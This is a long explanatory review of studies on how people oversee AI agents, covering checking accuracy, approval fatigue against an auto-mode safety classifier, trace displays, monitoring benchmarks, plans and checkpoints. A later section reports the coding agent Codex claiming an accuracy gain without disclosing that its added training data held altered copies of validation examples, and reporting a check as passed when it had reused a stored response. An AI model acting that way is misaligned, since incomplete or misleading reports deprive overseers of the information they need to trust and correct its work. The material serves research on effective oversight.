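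After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed or failed to fix the defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the timetable program (4.08 on average) as about the billing code (4.50). Seeing their first-round results barely lowered their confidence on tasks with silent defects, from 4.17 to 4.09.

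Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem in a narrower task. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a piece of code behaves. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both. If 10 of 100 assertions were wrong, a programmer judging at these rates would accept about 67 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. She would discard about 23 correct assertions, and the share of wrong ones would fall only from 10% of the original set to about 7% of the accepted assertions.

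In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who knew more about programming resolved more of the silent defects. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, the 23 intermediate ones 39%, and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest one. In the threshold model, knowledge of the subject raises *d*, the chance of catching a mistake by looking. Frequent use of agents may teach people how to give instructions and when to expect trouble, but it doesn't teach a beginner how a refund should appear in the code. Beginners were also no less confident than the others, so they had no warning that they needed help.

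Participants' detection rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They had learned from their first-round results that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and one suspected "there might be a trap in the questions". Users at work rarely get such feedback, so their detection rate may be closer to the first-round figure. It may be even lower, because participants knew in both rounds that researchers were studying them.

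### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting code, running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

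Most participants showed plenty of behavioural oversight. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks. To find out why they still missed so many defects, the researchers traced each case through the participant's messages, tests and edits. The 43 unresolved cases ended at these points:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
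| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

The counts are approximate because they depend on how the researchers classified participants' actions. One researcher classified all the material, and a second classified about a quarter of it and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

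In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. They usually understood the evidence once they had it, so the main difficulty was knowing what to test. The second round supports this, as participants were no more likely to do extra checks than before but recognised the defect more often.

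Office work raises the same difficulty. In *From Review to Reuse*, 20 regular users of agents reviewed completed runs that contained errors, some of which could not be found from the final output alone. They found errors mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. For the invoice owner, this means opening the paper merchant's PDF beside the renamed file. If she asks the agent to check its own work, it may repeat its mistake of reading 03/04/2026 as 4 March and tell her that the date is correct.

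Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The average was 4.14 out of 5 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave themselves a higher thoroughness rating for the one they resolved. But participants made these ratings after the task, so finding a bug may have led them to rate their checking as more thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others.

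### Why less typing went with better detection

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. They spent 62% of that time not typing in resolved cases and 42.5% in unresolved ones. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing in a resolved case and 2.5 in an unresolved one, so participants spent about 4.2 of the 5 extra minutes not typing.

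This is probably because participants were reading the code, going back to the requirements or thinking of cases that might break the program. An observer who counted keystrokes or messages would miss this work and would credit someone who kept asking the agent to check itself. Usage records have the same weakness. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish resolved cases from unresolved ones. Eye movements and smartwatch measurements of heart and breathing were not reliable guides either.

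But a product could not safely treat a pause in typing as a sign that the user is checking carefully. Participants who found a defect also had to get it fixed, and they may have spent some of the time without typing waiting for the agent's revision. People at home also stop typing when they look at their phones. Spending more time on a task didn't necessarily mean catching more defects, either. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable program and 6.1 on the billing code, but caught far fewer defects in the timetable program.

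### After a visible failure

The experiment offers some evidence that a visible failure makes people more attentive, and so better at catching a silent defect soon afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This suggests that a single success may be enough to make people inattentive again.

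The comparison is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people and the two groups did different mixes of tasks, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The published totals also disagree slightly. The two groups' resolved defects add up to 13, but the overall rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 of 35.

When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, participants resolved it 39% of the time. If a failure makes people more alert for only one task, that could explain detection rising to about 50% and then returning to about 39%, but not dropping to 9%. A success after a failure may reassure people more than an ordinary success does, or those six people may simply have been worse at finding defects. Overall, silent defects that came after a visible failure were no easier to catch than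 those that came before it.

A mistake may make people more vigilant only briefly. In the threshold model, one known mistake made the user watch for only two more clean runs. The earlier complacency experiments also give some reason to expect a brief effect, since people watched more closely when the automation kept alternating between better and worse performance. Measuring how quickly vigilance fades would require a larger experiment that varies the gap after a failure and randomly assigns people to each gap.

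### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Anthropic tested whether people notice an obvious danger among routine requests, rather than whether they can identify a silent defect. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

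The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Reviewers like these would therefore add little protection beyond the classifier. Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

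Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but the drop could also arise if people who click through prompts quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth one, because the late group would then contain more careless testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomly chose when each tester saw the dangerous command. It also doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could be only a few people, such as two out of 40.

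Anthropic also doesn't name the vendor or list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this test, either. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Testers who saw the dangerous command late refused it 5% of the time, not far above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse. If these testers refused harmless commands at about that 3% rate, they were hardly distinguishing the dangerous command from the rest.

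The company was justifying a change to its product. The testers had less reason to care than a developer whose own files are at risk, and in the threshold model they had almost nothing to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Developers protecting their own files would probably do better than the testers, but even if they refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only 41% of them.

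Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, but they chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

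### Email, travel and shopping

People without technical training can judge requests about their money and messages more easily than shell commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

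Of these participants, 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the tasks (40%) and refused the other 60%, more than four times the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which was unrequested but does little harm, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants had nothing real at stake, and people may also be happy to accept a useful suggestion.

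In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. These 44 people answered fewer prompts but allowed slightly more of the unwanted actions (46%). This suggests that giving people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them judge each one better. It doesn't show that approval fatigue is harmless, because eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants in both groups said they felt highly in control.

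Sometimes a permission prompt doesn't contain the information people need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem unless she knows what went into the file.

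In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests involving email, documents and purchasing, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the requests that broke the instructions. With the original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. With a summary that linked the relevant steps, they approved 24%, but the difference between the summary and the log could be due to chance. The log therefore helped people a good deal, at least when it was on screen as they made the decision. They also took longer with the log, a median of 38.6 seconds per request compared with 16.3 with the ordinary prompt.

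*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing how people monitor an agent during a run. Its 22 participants did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with the agent, and letting it play counted as approval. The researchers had not mentioned that the websites contained manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data.

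People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four, and less often in two. They tended to stop the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so they avoided some manipulations without recognising them. But they were slightly less likely to notice a manipulation while supervising, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had chosen. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

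Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Participants who supervised the agent did worst in those five, avoiding the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time. Each figure is based on about a dozen people or fewer, but the supervisors seem to have contributed least where the agent left the decision to them.

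### How much watching is worth

None of these experiments measures what a user gains by watching a run instead of checking the result afterwards. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* mostly examined code that the agent had already written. Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues tested decisions about single requests, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared supervising an agent with doing the task alone. A direct test would plant silent defects in a set of runs, let some people follow the traces live, and give others only the finished work from those runs and the same amount of time.

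The results suggest that what a watcher catches depends both on how closely they look and on whether they think of the right thing to try. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command in front of them and mainly needed to read it, so more attention should have helped. Attention alone would not have been enough in the billing task, because participants also had to think of trying a refund. Under the threshold model, with the earlier figures of 4 minutes' effort and 60 minutes at stake, and the detection rates from *Looks Fine to Me* as a rough guide, looking for a defect like the one in the billing code is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is above 9%. For a defect like the one in the timetable program, the chance has to be above 80%.

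The value of careful reading also depends on how common bad requests are. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants who had the full log took about 22 seconds longer per decision and refused 22.5 more of every 100 bad requests than those without it. Since half the requests were bad, they spent about 3.3 extra minutes for each additional bad action they stopped. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, that time would rise to about 28 hours. It would probably be even longer in practice, because Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when bad requests are rare. If users could read carefully only the one request in 20 that they can't undo, and all the bad requests that matter were among those, the time would fall to about 1.4 hours.

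## Studies of how to display an agent's work

Users spend less time on careful reading if the display directs them to the few steps that need it. Designers have proposed several layouts for showing an agent's work, and researchers have tested a few related layouts to see what problems people catch when using them.

### Four ways to lay out a trace

*Showing AI agent work in UI requires progressive disclosure* lists four patterns that Wroblewski saw emerging in agent products in early 2026. They are design proposals, and the summary includes no measurements of how well people check an agent's work using them.

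The first pattern groups results and puts the details in a side panel. In the invoice run, the main column might show "Read 120 invoices", "Moved 120 files" and "Drafted one email", and clicking a line would open its steps in the panel. A watcher can inspect one group without losing her place, but she has to choose which to open, and the misread date is one of 120 entries in the first group. Someone who isn't watching gets a short list of outcomes and can leave the panel closed.

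An expandable timeline lists the agent's steps in order and hides the details of each step until the user opens it. This suits someone following the run, who mostly wants to know what the agent is doing now and what it just did. Someone who hasn't been following it can see how far the run got, but has to search a chronological list for the important steps.

In the two-column pattern, the left column shows the agent's decisions and choice of tools while it works, and results appear on the right. When the run ends, the left column collapses into a summary. Wroblewski considers this layout particularly effective because the agent's work serves as a detailed progress indicator, so users don't have to watch a spinner. Users who watch the run can follow the process while they can still interrupt it. Those who come back after it ends see the results, but the process column has collapsed just when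 they might first want to read it.

The smallest pattern is a single status line that expands on request. It takes so little space that a user could keep several agents on one screen, which suits people who don't watch their agents work. Someone who does watch would have to keep the line expanded, because each new status replaces the last.

The summary also recommends showing less of the process by default, making steps less prominent as their number grows, and shifting the focus to the output once it appears. Users who are still deciding whether to trust the agent could open the rest. The summary doesn't specify what should stay visible. A product that collapses whatever is old or repetitive will hide the misread date along with 119 other readings.

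### What people miss in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its ordinary display shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can click an icon beside a step to see the matching screenshot.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to switch between tasks. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could watch the browser, take it over or change the plan. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of 12 for the aquarium. The researchers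 had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so this is not a normal failure rate, but it meant participants had many errors to catch.

For six participants in the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of them noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching live at that moment.

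The agent's trace for one participant listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the trace and believed it. Reading more of the agent's text would not have revealed the error, because only the browser window showed what was in the cart.

Participants who turned to other work found the trace hard to follow when they returned to it. One said that after missing the point at the time, "it's hard for me to go back". Most complained that the text, screenshots or plans were verbose and repetitive. Many read the final answer first and looked at the trace only if something seemed unlikely.

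Participants also differed on what counted as a mistake. One saw that the agent had found five of the six relevant recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". Others decided what they wanted only after seeing the options. A display can show what the agent left out so that the user can decide whether it matters.

### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries and kept the full trace available beside them. Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task. They judged whether the agent's answer was correct, or said they had too little information to tell.

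A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases that linked to screenshots. A "specification" had one list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or left blank, and another of the assumptions the agent had made. For example, when answering a question about the price of a museum membership, the agent assumed that the family didn't want to bring guests.

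| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8 min 45 s |

The specification did best, but the comparison is weak. The percentages in the first column represent 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each summary was also tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Its readers spent over two minutes longer on each answer and consulted the full trace more often, and this extra checking may have helped as much as the lists did.

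Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows which steps the agent took but not whether each one went well. For the invoice run, it might read "open invoice, read date, move to month folder". Those steps are reasonable, but the agent still put an April invoice in the March folder. A specification could include the line "Assumed that dates give the month first", which the owner could recognise as wrong for her paper merchant's invoices.

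Some participants couldn't see how the specification's separate items fit into the run as a whole, and one found the context "very torn apart".

On average, participants ranked the specification first by preference and the full trace last. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first. Each of the four displays was somebody's favourite and somebody else's least favourite. Letting users choose a display in settings would therefore satisfy more of them than any single layout, but some would choose one they considered worse for finding mistakes.

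### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unsettled, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick.

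Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
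| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The four-point difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface scored higher only because participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new one. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 41 seconds less with the new interface, a reduction of about 15%.

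Participants were more confident with the new interface, but no more accurate. Their confidence rose most, by more than a point, in wrong answers that they had accepted. With the ordinary trace, they felt much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to check again. They felt about equally sure of both with the new interface. Programmers in the earlier experiments were also confident in defective work, but here the display seems to have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

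These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved in catching wrong answers includes zero. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the extra confidence, which is plausible because some ticks repeated a false claim by the agent. They also note that participants could search the web and that many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. People at home would rarely put that much effort into a low-stakes question.

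The second and third studies also tested only how people review an agent's work after it has finished, so they can't show which display would help someone watching an agent stop it before it does something irreversible.

### Something to do during a short wait

Pu and colleagues studied what users do while the agent works. Besides switching to other work, seven of their 12 interviewees looked at their phones or social media during waits, which one described as "not a good use of time". Some who stayed tried to plan their next step, but they couldn't write it down or discuss it without opening another window, and a new chat there would have no information about the run. They wanted help that was easy to ignore, and one expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do".

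The team built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. Sidecar can read the conversation, the trace and the work in progress, but can't change any of it. Two short lists below the chat show choices the agent has made that the user did not specify and ideas she might explore. If the agent is building a tool for planning a shared meal, the first list might include the formula it chose for the number of dishes. The user can ask about the formula, sketch an alternative and draft her next instruction while she waits.

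Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight made short videos with an AI system and eight built small web tools, and each person worked for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without. The median wait was just over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it. With Sidecar, they also reported making more progress, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

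Participants who stayed in the tab were not necessarily monitoring the agent. Many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. Participants gave slightly higher ratings with Sidecar for understanding what the agent was doing and for noticing choices they hadn't asked for, but both differences could be due to chance. Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions during a run, and one stopped the agent because of such a discovery. Pu and colleagues did not plant any mistakes, so we don't know how many unwanted decisions people missed.

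Sidecar's list of decisions gives people who watch the agent something shorter to read than the trace, but people who wouldn't otherwise watch now have work to do while they wait. That work may be worthwhile on a design task, where the user's ideas can improve the result, but the invoice owner delegated her filing so that she could do something else. Some of Sidecar's appeal may also wear off, since five participants mentioned its novelty.

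The experiment also showed that different users need different details. A designer who couldn't code had no use for a decision about an algorithm, but wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing. Another participant was still following up on the last suggestion when new ones arrived.

Pu and colleagues wanted to predict how long each wait would last, but their predictions were too inaccurate, partly because they tended to overestimate. Sidecar therefore relies on the time already elapsed. This suggests that a status line may be unable to reliably tell people who aren't watching when to come back, which is the information they would find most useful.

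### Finding the choices that nobody mentioned

In Sidecar, an AI model picks out the decisions that a user should see. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests how well models do this kind of work. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, contains three sets of 100 examples from software projects.

For the SpecGAP set, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining documentation doesn't cover. For SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program in ways the existing tests did not detect, and the monitor has to find the changes. For the third set, FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions from the SWE-chat collection and cut each one off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor has to identify that decision and cite the evidence for it.

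FeedbackTrace comes closest to testing what a display would need a monitor to do. When the eight models read the original sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of them. The researchers also tried the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which groups each request with the actions and responses that followed and keeps links to the original records. With it, the range rose to 37% to 61%. The models had some help, because the researchers told them in the instructions that every session contained a decision worth reporting.

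A separate test of three models included sessions with nothing to report. With the grouped evidence, GLM-5.3 raised an alert in 54% of the sessions that needed one and 16% of those that didn't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 94% and 84%, respectively. If one run in ten contains a choice the user should know about, and she opens a trace only after an alert, then in 100 runs with GLM-5.3 she would open about 20 traces and find about five of the ten that matter. Opening 20 at random, she would find two on average. With Luna, she would open 85 traces and find nine of the ten, but opening 85 at random would find eight or nine.

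Long records were harder for the models, as they are for people. For three models reading the original FeedbackTrace sessions, the average share with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The researchers also found that when these models were given the grouped evidence, every FeedbackTrace failure occurred with the relevant events in the model's input. The models did not recognise the importance of those events or explain them correctly.

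FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user eventually objected to, so it can't include silent defects that the user never noticed, as might have happened with the misread date. SilentSwap partly fills this gap because the researchers planted its changes themselves. On SilentSwap, the best model scored about 0.6 out of 1 for locating the code responsible.

### An example of an undisclosed choice

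In one case in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to choose the best settings for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier learned from 200 training examples, and another 120 validation examples were used to check how well it handled items it had not seen.

With its original settings, the classifier got 86 of the 120 validation examples right. Codex then tried a version with 80 extra training examples, which got 90 right. It chose that version and reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points, but did not report that eight of the extra examples were slightly altered copies of validation examples. Since the new version got only four more right, those eight copies could account for the whole improvement.

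None of the four display patterns would necessarily reveal this. A status line might read "Testing configuration 4 of 4". A timeline would show the data loading, the training runs and the scores, but a watcher would find the problem only if she opened the loading step and traced where the extra examples came from. Someone who had not been watching might see "Best accuracy 75.0%, up from 71.7%" after the process column collapsed.

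A more useful display would put a warning beside the score: "Training data includes 8 altered copies of test examples. The improvement may not be real." A link would show each copy next to its original, and a button would restore the earlier settings. Anyone who read the score would see the warning, and a user who doubted it could check the copies in a minute.

A monitor can supply such a warning. When the researchers added a review system that used their grouped evidence, Codex traced the extra examples, disclosed the problem and kept the original settings. However, they ran each of their five cases only once with the system and once without, and they built all five around problems that people had already documented. The cases therefore don't show how often a monitor would find such choices in ordinary work.

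### Full traces and summaries

Another of the Codex cases supports keeping a full trace. Codex had to check a program's connection to an outside service, and reported that the check had passed. All four parts had passed, but the detailed record showed that the program had reused a stored response instead of making a live request. A summary that read "4 of 4 checks passed" would have been true but misleading. Anyone who later had to explain why the service didn't work would need the full record.

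People checking an answer need details too. All 12 participants in the third Magentic-UI study used the text of the trace at some point, even with the new interface. But the accountability argument is mainly about what a product stores, rather than what it displays during the run.

The main argument for summaries is that people have limited attention. The Magentic-UI participants struggled with long traces, and many survey respondents said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning. Pu and colleagues also cite work by Fernandes and others in which long reasoning traces could impair people's performance and make them poor at judging how well they had done. If so, a longer display can be worse even for a person who reads it.

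An agent's displayed reasoning may not match the process behind its actions, which is a good reason to give that reasoning less space. But this doesn't favour summaries in general. If the agent writes the summary from its own account of the run, the summary will contain the same errors, and the reader will have less to compare them with.

Building both the trace and the summary from what the software recorded would help. For the pizza order, the number of items can come from the shop's cart. For the invoices, the computer's file system can supply each file's old and new location, regardless of what the agent reports. These records are more reliable about what the agent did, but they don't show whether it was right. For example, the file system would correctly list the paper merchant's invoice in the March folder even if it belonged elsewhere.

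### A short default with detail on demand

A common compromise is to show a short version of the agent's work and let users open the rest. Participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for this, and it could suit both users who watch the agent and those who don't.

However, people may rarely open the detail. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants' only task was to judge whether the answer was correct, and the full trace was available beside every summary, but they consulted it only 14 times in about 105 judgements. When the summary was a flowchart, they misjudged 14 of 23 wrong answers and consulted the trace four times in all. In the first study, participants described opening the details after something in the result looked wrong, but a silent defect produces no such sign. Detail on demand therefore mostly helps people who already suspect a problem, while people who aren't watching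 the agent depend on what the summary includes.

The short version has to include anything that might change the user's decision, including assumptions that affect the result, things the agent looked for and couldn't find, and any departure from the user's instructions. For the aquarium task, two sentences would be enough: "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it. I assumed that you live outside Washington State." A user could read them in a few seconds. Most of the affected participants either had to discover these things themselves or never did.

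The new Magentic-UI interface listed requirements and assumptions, but participants did not catch more wrong answers with it, so even a good list may not be enough. Some participants also wondered whether a short list of assumptions meant that the agent had made few or that the list was incomplete. The list might help more if it marked a requirement as met only after an independent check, and otherwise marked it as unchecked.

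In the invoice run, the agent never noticed that 03/04/2026 was ambiguous, so it would have no assumption to report. An ordinary program without AI could find the problem by flagging every date in which the first two numbers are different and neither is above 12, because such a date has two possible readings. On its own, this rule would flag too many invoices. In a 30-day month, 11 days produce an ambiguous date, so if all 120 invoices used numbers for the month and their dates were evenly spread, the owner would get about 44 warnings.

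The program could cut that number by comparing each supplier's invoices. If the merchant's other invoice is dated 25/03/2026, the merchant writes the day first, because there is no twenty-fifth month. The program can then tell that the second invoice is from 3 April and that the agent has put it in the wrong folder. The short version needs only one more line: "One invoice from the paper merchant may be in the wrong month." The owner has to see that line before the agent emails the merchant about a missing April invoice.

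## Studies of plans, checkpoints and permission rules

A warning on the display helps only if the user reads it before the agent acts. Designers can also make the agent stop and ask the user, but they must choose whether it does so before any work starts, at certain points in the run, or only for certain kinds of action.

### Approving the plan

A plan is short, and it is easy to correct because the agent hasn't done anything yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use this opportunity. In the study, 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking flights. About half could edit the agent's plan, and the others had to accept it. In each group, some participants then approved or corrected every action, while others let the agent carry out the plan on its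 own.

Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were correct. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. Letting people edit a plan did not make their trust match the plan's quality any better.

One task was to make two currency exchanges. The plan put both in a single step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Comparing the plan with the request wouldn't reveal the problem, because the plan included both exchanges. Users would also have to remember the limit of one action per step, which the tutorial had explained.

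He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of what the task required. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The researchers did not test this explanation directly, such as by showing some people the same flawed plan in an untidy form. The explanation fits the flowchart study, in which people accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

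All three correct plans also became worse on average when participants could edit them. In the alarm task, when the agent then ran unsupervised, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%.

About a third of the runs that started from a correct plan (235 of 717) still went wrong. For a trip to Japan, the agent had a good plan but usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the actions helped, but most people still missed the problem. Participants who approved each action got the right result in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who let the agent run.

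The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. Participants had little at stake beyond a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result. Claude Code users, who work on their own projects, reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't show that they are good at finding hidden flaws, since they may reject a plan because they want something different.

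He et al. suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step. In the currency task, the user would then see only one exchange, although she had asked for two. An invoice agent could also test the step "read the dates" on a few files and preview the results. If the preview showed "03/04/2026" read as 4 March instead of 3 April, the owner might notice the mistake before the agent moved anything.

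### Scheduling checkpoints

A checkpoint partway through a run can catch mistakes that a plan doesn't reveal. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats checkpoint placement as a scheduling problem. The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents. Participants mostly checked the work only at the end, and seven were dissatisfied with this. If a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and read forward to the first bad step. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while it redid the work from there.

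The researchers' model adds up the time all this takes. For each step, it uses four quantities:

- the probability that the agent performs the step correctly;
- the time the user needs to confirm that the work so far is right;
- the time she needs to inspect that one step when searching for a mistake;
- the time the agent needs to redo it.

The model assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. The time spent explaining a correction doesn't affect where the checkpoints go, because the user has to explain it wherever she finds the mistake.

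Small chances of error add up quickly. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Suppose each step takes 20 seconds and the agent goes wrong at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. If she checks after step 5, it must redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. The chance of a mistake in the first five steps is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and catching it after step 5 saves 100 seconds, so the checkpoint saves about 41 seconds on average. It is worthwhile if the check takes less time than that.

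In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). Time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

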